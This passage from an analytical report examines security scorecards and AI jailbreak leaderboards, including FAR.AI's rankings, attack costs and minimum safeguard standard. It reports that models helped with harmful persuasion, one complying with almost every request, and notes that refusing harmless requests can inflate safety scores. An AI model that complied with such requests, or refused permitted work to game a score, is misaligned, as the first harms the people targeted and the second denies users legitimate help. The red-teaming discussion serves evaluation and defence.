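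The new NSS has moved into AI. In March 2026 it published two papers for companies that use AI, written with F5, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. *AI security beyond the model*, which has two NSS authors and five contributors from those companies, argues that protecting the model isn't enough because the worst weaknesses are often in the data and tools connected to it. It therefore calls guardrails "essential". The companion paper suggests questions to ask guardrail vendors.

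The argument is mostly sound, but F5 sells guardrails and NSS sells tests of them, so the conclusion suits both. The paper doesn't assess any particular product, which limits the harm bias could do.

NSS Labs has since published a method for testing guardrails. It invited vendors and their customers to comment on a draft, but says it doesn't show vendors all the test cases in advance. This seems a sensible compromise, because vendors can object to an unfair method but can't prepare for every attack.

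### A test without a ranking

MITRE, an American nonprofit that does much of its security work for the US government, has run its ATT&CK Evaluations since 2019. In these tests, it imitates the methods of real hacking groups and records how security products respond. MITRE publishes the results without ranking the products or naming a winner, partly because different buyers need different things.

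Vendors declared themselves the winners instead. Palo Alto Networks said it had detected 100% of the attackers' techniques in two successive rounds, and CrowdStrike advertised "100% detection. 100% protection" on its website. If product A detects all 100 steps of an attack but raises 5,000 alerts, while product B detects 95 steps and raises 50 alerts, A's vendor can truthfully advertise perfect detection and B's can truthfully advertise 99% fewer alerts. A small security team would probably be better off with B.

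An analyst at the research firm Forrester told SecurityWeek that vendors claiming 100% were probably showing only their best results, using settings no customer would choose, or treating a chance to learn as a competition. In 2024, MITRE began recording how many alerts each product raised, which made it easier to spot products that detected everything by raising alarms constantly.

Many vendors have since stopped taking part. Techzine (2025) counted 30 participants in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all withdrew from the 2025 round, and gave similar reasons:

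- **Microsoft** wanted to concentrate on its internal security programme and on new products, according to Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*.
- **SentinelOne (2025)** wanted its engineers to work on projects for customers.
- **Palo Alto Networks** wanted to speed up work on its platform.

MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, accepted that the tests took vendors a lot of time. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), he added that MITRE might have made the 2025 test too hard and that it had let an annual planning forum with vendors lapse. An engineering director at CrowdStrike, which took part in 2025 but not in 2024, called the evaluations "vendor theater" and said companies spent heavily on publicity rather than on better security.

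A third of the vendors had already left by 2024, so a harder test in 2025 can't be why they left. The end of the forum and the new alert count fit the timing better, but that doesn't prove that either caused vendors to leave. Clancy planned to revive the forum for 2026. That could bring vendors back, but it would also give them more say over the test, and some of them may have left because it was too hard.

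Withdrawals make the results less useful to buyers, even if every published number is accurate. A vendor that expects a bad result can stay out, and buyers can't tell whether it did so for that reason or because it was too busy. A developer can't withdraw a released AI model from F5's or Cisco's scorecard in the same way.

### Rating companies from the outside

BitSight and SecurityScorecard rate companies' security instead of products. They mostly work without access to a company's internal systems. According to JD Supra (2017), such firms typically collect public data without the company's knowledge, including from hackers' forums. They also look for poorly configured systems, such as an email domain that a fraudster could easily use to impersonate the company. BitSight scores companies from 250 to 900, where higher is better, much like a consumer credit score.

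Customers use the scores to check suppliers, and insurers use them to assess risk. A company can therefore lose business over an error. For example, a rater might blame a bank for an infected computer at a subsidiary the bank sold the year before. In Insurance Journal's *U.S. Firms Issue Principles for Cyber Risk Ratings Used by Insurers* (2017), JPMorgan's security chief complained that raters kept their methods secret.

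There is some evidence that information gathered from outside an organisation's network can predict breaches. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, a 2015 paper, Yang Liu and other researchers combined 258 such measurements in a model. It flagged 90% of the organisations that later had an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. Mingyan Liu, one of the researchers, co-founded a company that sold such predictions. The credit-scoring company FICO bought that company in 2016.

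That sounds very accurate, but most flagged companies would still be fine. If 100 of 10,000 companies had a breach in a year, the model would correctly flag 90 of them and wrongly flag 990 others:

90 ÷ (90 + 990) = 8.3%

About 0.1% of unflagged companies would have a breach. An insurer with thousands of customers could use the difference in breach rates between flagged and unflagged companies, but one bad score isn't enough reason for a buyer to drop a supplier.

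In 2022 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan reported that BitSight's ratings correlated with cyber incidents in Marsh McLennan's records. This is closer to a test of a commercial score, but Marsh McLennan did the study with BitSight, which had an interest in the result. The correlation also doesn't show that a company becomes safer by raising its score, since it might fix the problems a scanner can see and neglect the ones inside its network.

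In June 2017, rated companies and raters agreed on a set of rules, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Principles for Fair and Accurate Security Ratings* (2017). Under these rules, a rated company should be able to see its score and the data that changed it, even if it isn't a customer. It can challenge the score and supply corrections, and the rater should mark the score as disputed until the dispute is settled. Raters should also validate their methods and give notice before changing them. Whether a company buys a rater's services shouldn't directly affect its score.

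The principles gave rated companies a clear basis for complaints, and SecurityScorecard now says that users must be able to verify its findings. But the principles set no penalties and name nobody to enforce them. They also say that raters shouldn't publicise individual companies' scores. This protects companies from embarrassment but makes it harder for independent researchers to check whether low scores are followed by more breaches.

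### Applying this to AI scorecards

The developer of a closed AI model could write terms like CrowdStrike's into its contracts with users, including scorecard publishers. The Delaware ruling offers publishers only limited protection. The judge cited a US law that voids some bans on reviews in standard contracts, but only as evidence of the public interest in product tests. He didn't strike down CrowdStrike's terms, and suggested that the customer that supplied the software might have broken its contract. Before signing a contract, a large buyer could negotiate the right to test the model and share the results.

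Developers should also have a way to dispute a score. A publisher could easily repeat NSS's mistake with Falcon by testing an AI model with a safety setting turned off that customers normally have on. Cisco and Microsoft both supported the 2017 principles, but Cisco's leaderboard announcement doesn't describe a process for correcting scores.

AI scorecard publishers couldn't copy the principles exactly without revealing their private test prompts. They could instead show the developer the settings and a sample of the judge's decisions, and mark the score as disputed while they investigate. The publisher should still make the final decision.

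Finally, publishers need to check that they are testing what customers get. Qihoo's altered downloads show that getting a product from a public source isn't always enough. An AI scorecard publisher could ask several existing customers to run some of its prompts through their own accounts, with the same settings. If 5% of 400 attacks succeeded on the publisher's account and 15% of 400 succeeded on customers' accounts, the 10-point difference, with a margin of error of about four points, would be strong evidence that customers were not getting the same protection as the publisher.

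## Do buyers and developers act on the scores?

A published score can improve safety if buyers switch to safer products or if producers make theirs safer to avoid a bad grade. Restaurants and hospitals have responded to report cards, but not always in ways that made people safer. Some AI developers' models have improved after bad results came out, though other causes could explain the improvements.

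### Switching and improving

Suppose two AI models each have half the customers, and attacks succeed 10% of the time against one and 2% against the other. The average customer faces a rate of 6%. If half of the weaker model's customers switch, the average falls to:

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

If nobody switches but the weaker model's developer halves its rate, the average falls to:

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 2% = 3.5%

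Scores could improve safety even if most buyers ignore them. A developer has more reason to improve its product if it expects to lose sales, but an embarrassing headline may be enough. The improvement also protects customers who have never heard of the scorecard.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began issuing hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied inspections and sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B, on average. Inspection scores also rose by about 5%.

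Inspectors might have become more lenient, so Jin and Leslie also checked hospital admissions for food-related illness. Admissions fell by 20%, more than they could explain by customers switching to cleaner restaurants, so they concluded that restaurants had improved their hygiene.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions have adopted restaurant grades since then, and supporters often cited the fall in illness. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the grades probably didn't cause it. They extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades began, and admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that hadn't changed their restaurant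 grading, they found almost the same "effect" there.

A better estimate compares Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, then subtracts the same comparison for digestive illnesses that don't come from food. Ho and colleagues measure changes in logarithms, where −0.19 means a fall of about 17%. Food-related admissions changed by −0.19 in both places, while other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 elsewhere:

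(−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01

That is effectively zero. Applying Jin and Leslie's original formula to the same places gives −0.28, a fall of about 24%. That formula relies on the false assumption that both kinds of illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions did fall compared with central and northern California, and that the grades might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, for example if a restaurant chain cleaned up all its branches. But such a spillover can't explain a decline that began before the grades did. Ho and colleagues have the stronger case on illness, but they didn't re-examine the revenue or inspection scores, so customers and restaurants may still have responded to the grades.

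Buyers may respond more when they see a score at the moment they choose. In an experiment described in *Digitizing Disclosure*, posting San Francisco's hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with the others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to get a second alert. A warning in a cloud company's menu of AI models might influence buyers who would never visit F5's website.

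### Surgeons' report cards

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania introduced report cards on heart bypass surgery. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002) studied their effects using national data on patients at risk of heart surgery and covered by Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. The report cards made doctors and hospitals more selective about which patients they treated. One benefit was that a larger share of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for complex cases (NBER, *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*). But overall, care used more resources and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

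A surgeon who is scored on death rates might avoid sick patients. Suppose a surgeon has 80 patients with a 2% risk of death and 20 with a 10% risk. The expected death rate is 3.6%. If the surgeon turns away ten of the sicker patients, the rate falls to 2.9%, although the surgeon is no more skilful and ten people have lost their operation. Adjusting the score for patients' health helps, but a surgeon may notice risks that the adjustment misses. Refusing harmless requests can raise an AI model's score in much the same way.

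### What public agencies learn from AI suppliers

Public agencies often have to judge an AI product from what its supplier tells them. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions that a coalition of US state and local governments created for AI suppliers to fill in. They interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies, and examined 39 completed forms.

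Buyers could usually learn what a product was for, but not how well it worked. On a three-point scale, 16 forms got full marks for describing the product's uses and limits, while 22 got the lowest mark for describing the training data. More than half of the forms (21) contained no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure without giving a number. One supplier claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but buyers can learn little from that figure without knowing what the test was.

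Suppliers had reasons to say little. Many saw the form as advertising, and some feared that public-records laws would let competitors read their answers. Others had built their products on another company's model and didn't know how that company had trained it.

Agencies often fell back on SOC 2 and ISO certificates, which cover a supplier's general practices, because no comparable certificate covered how a model behaves. An AI scorecard could partly fill this gap. If a supplier named the model it used, an agency could look up the model's score instead of relying on the supplier's description, though it would still need to test the finished product.

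The study doesn't show how much weight buyers would give an outside score. Agencies differ in what they want to know. One finance specialist told the researchers, "We don't want to get technical about how [the AI] works", while other staff wanted details of training data and risks. Both agencies and suppliers acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret technical answers. This is an argument for a simple score, but it also makes a misleading one harder to spot.

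Larger buyers have similar problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* says that the US Defense Department lacks standardised, enforceable AI safety benchmarks, and that these would improve its purchasing decisions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI companies publish more about their systems and that outsiders verify their safety claims.

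A cloud company that sells several developers' models could test more directly whether scores affect purchases by comparing each model's sales before and after a new score appears. It would have to account for price changes and new releases, which often matter more to customers than a score does.

### Have developers responded?

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's July 2026 results, says that FAR.AI sent companies an unredacted version before publication. FAR.AI also gave xAI and Google full transcripts of successful attacks on their models. Neither company appears to have replied publicly.

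xAI's models have since improved on a different test. Grok 4.5 scored 45.20 on F5's CASI in August, while Grok 4.7 High ranks third in F5 Labs' newest table with 93.31. This coincides with the publication of FAR.AI's results, but there are other possible explanations:

- F5 had also ranked Grok 4.5 last, so xAI may have been responding to F5.
- xAI may have acted on FAR.AI's private report and would have done so without any public ranking.
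- In May, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed to let the US government's CAISI test their models before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.
- F5 changes its attacks every month, and Grok's score had jumped once before after xAI changed its safeguards.

Gray Swan's tracker includes Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon, but Gray Swan uses different attacks from FAR.AI, so its results can't show whether Google fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found. Repeating FAR.AI's test would be better evidence.

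The leaderboard can't be why Anthropic and OpenAI did well in July, because both had been building their defences for more than a year. Anthropic introduced filters against universal jailbreaks with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers of protection to ChatGPT Agent two months later. xAI's progress before the leaderboard was uneven. Among FAR.AI's expert-designed attacks, ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons worked on Grok 4.3 and none worked on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was no better in the other four fields.

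FAR.AI had already followed up an earlier test, with mixed results. In August 2025, it published a test of whether models would try to persuade people to accept harmful ideas, such as joining a terrorist group. Even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models six months later. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, up from 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

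Publicity may have helped improve GPT and Claude, but their rates had already been falling. It clearly wasn't enough to improve Gemini. Gemini's rate had also varied widely between earlier versions, so one better or worse result is weak evidence of whether Google was responding to the test.

Grades for whole companies haven't led to obvious improvement either. Fortune (2025) reported in December that the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's index was a C+, and that xAI and DeepSeek had grades in the D range. Five of the eight companies had answered the institute's survey, so they took some notice of the index. By the following summer, the best grade was still a C+, and xAI and DeepSeek had fallen to Fs. A change in the experts or indicators could explain part of the fall.

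FAR.AI could measure the effect of publicity by privately telling every developer about its weaknesses, then delaying publication for a random half of them. Suppose attack success rates fell from 60% to 30% for the developers it named immediately, and from 60% to 40% for the others. Publicity would then account for about 10 points of the 30-point improvement. With so few developers, FAR.AI would need several rounds to rule out chance, and the delay would mean that some buyers learned about weaknesses later.

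### FAR.AI's minimum standard

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the ranking. The standard describes common jailbreak techniques and ways to combine them. A model fails the standard if any known or easily discovered version of these attacks reliably gets it to help with cyberattacks or weapons that could kill many people.

Developers can choose their own defences. FAR.AI set the standard at a level developers can reach with methods that competitors already use and have described publicly, such as filters on requests and replies, and monitors that check a model's reasoning. A developer would therefore find it hard to argue that the standard is impossible to meet.

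Developers may gain a lot by copying competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the written safety policies of 12 developers. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54%, three times the median. That is still far from full marks, so a standard based on current practice can leave serious weaknesses.

Failing FAR.AI's test is much stronger evidence than passing it. The automated judge missed 23.6% of successful attacks in a check against human decisions, but wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed ones as successes. If those rates applied to a jailbreak that really worked on 95% of requests, its measured success rate would be:

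0.95 × 0.764 + 0.05 × 0.023 = 72.7%

That is below FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters, so the test would miss it. The standard also leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, though FAR.AI plans to include them in later versions.

### Why a minimum may do more than a ranking

Someone who wants help building a weapon can try several models and use the easiest one to break. The cost to the attacker is therefore the lowest cost among all the models capable of helping:

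attacker's cost = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

An attacker can choose whichever model costs least to break, which in FAR.AI's July ranking was Grok 4.5 at $58. Making Claude ten times harder to break wouldn't change that figure, nor would persuading every honest customer to leave Grok while xAI still sold it. If xAI raised the cost of breaking Grok to $14,000, the attacker could break Gemini for $278 instead. xAI and Google would both have to improve, as a minimum standard would require.

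A ranking is more useful against prompt injection. A thief who wants a particular company's customer list has to get past the model that company uses, so the company protects itself by switching to a safer one.

A minimum standard for closed models would do less if attackers could get the same help from an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 had a weak CASI score, but in July F5 gave it a capability score of 51.1%, within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8's. A minimum also gives developers no reason to do more than it requires, unless its publisher keeps raising it.

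FAR.AI suggests that governments could require its standard when they buy AI, but no government or large buyer appears to have done so yet. Emmerson and colleagues cite FAR.AI's technical report in their work on evidence for the EU's rules, which shows academic interest but not adoption. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a different tool, proposed by the developers' Frontier Model Forum, that grades individual jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. This could help developers decide which weaknesses to fix first, but it wouldn't set a minimum level of security for their models.

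A purchasing rule would affect only developers that want government contracts, and attackers could still use other developers' models. RAND studied security rules in high-risk industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that government agencies and industry groups had introduced common standards because they believed market forces alone wouldn't produce adequate protection.
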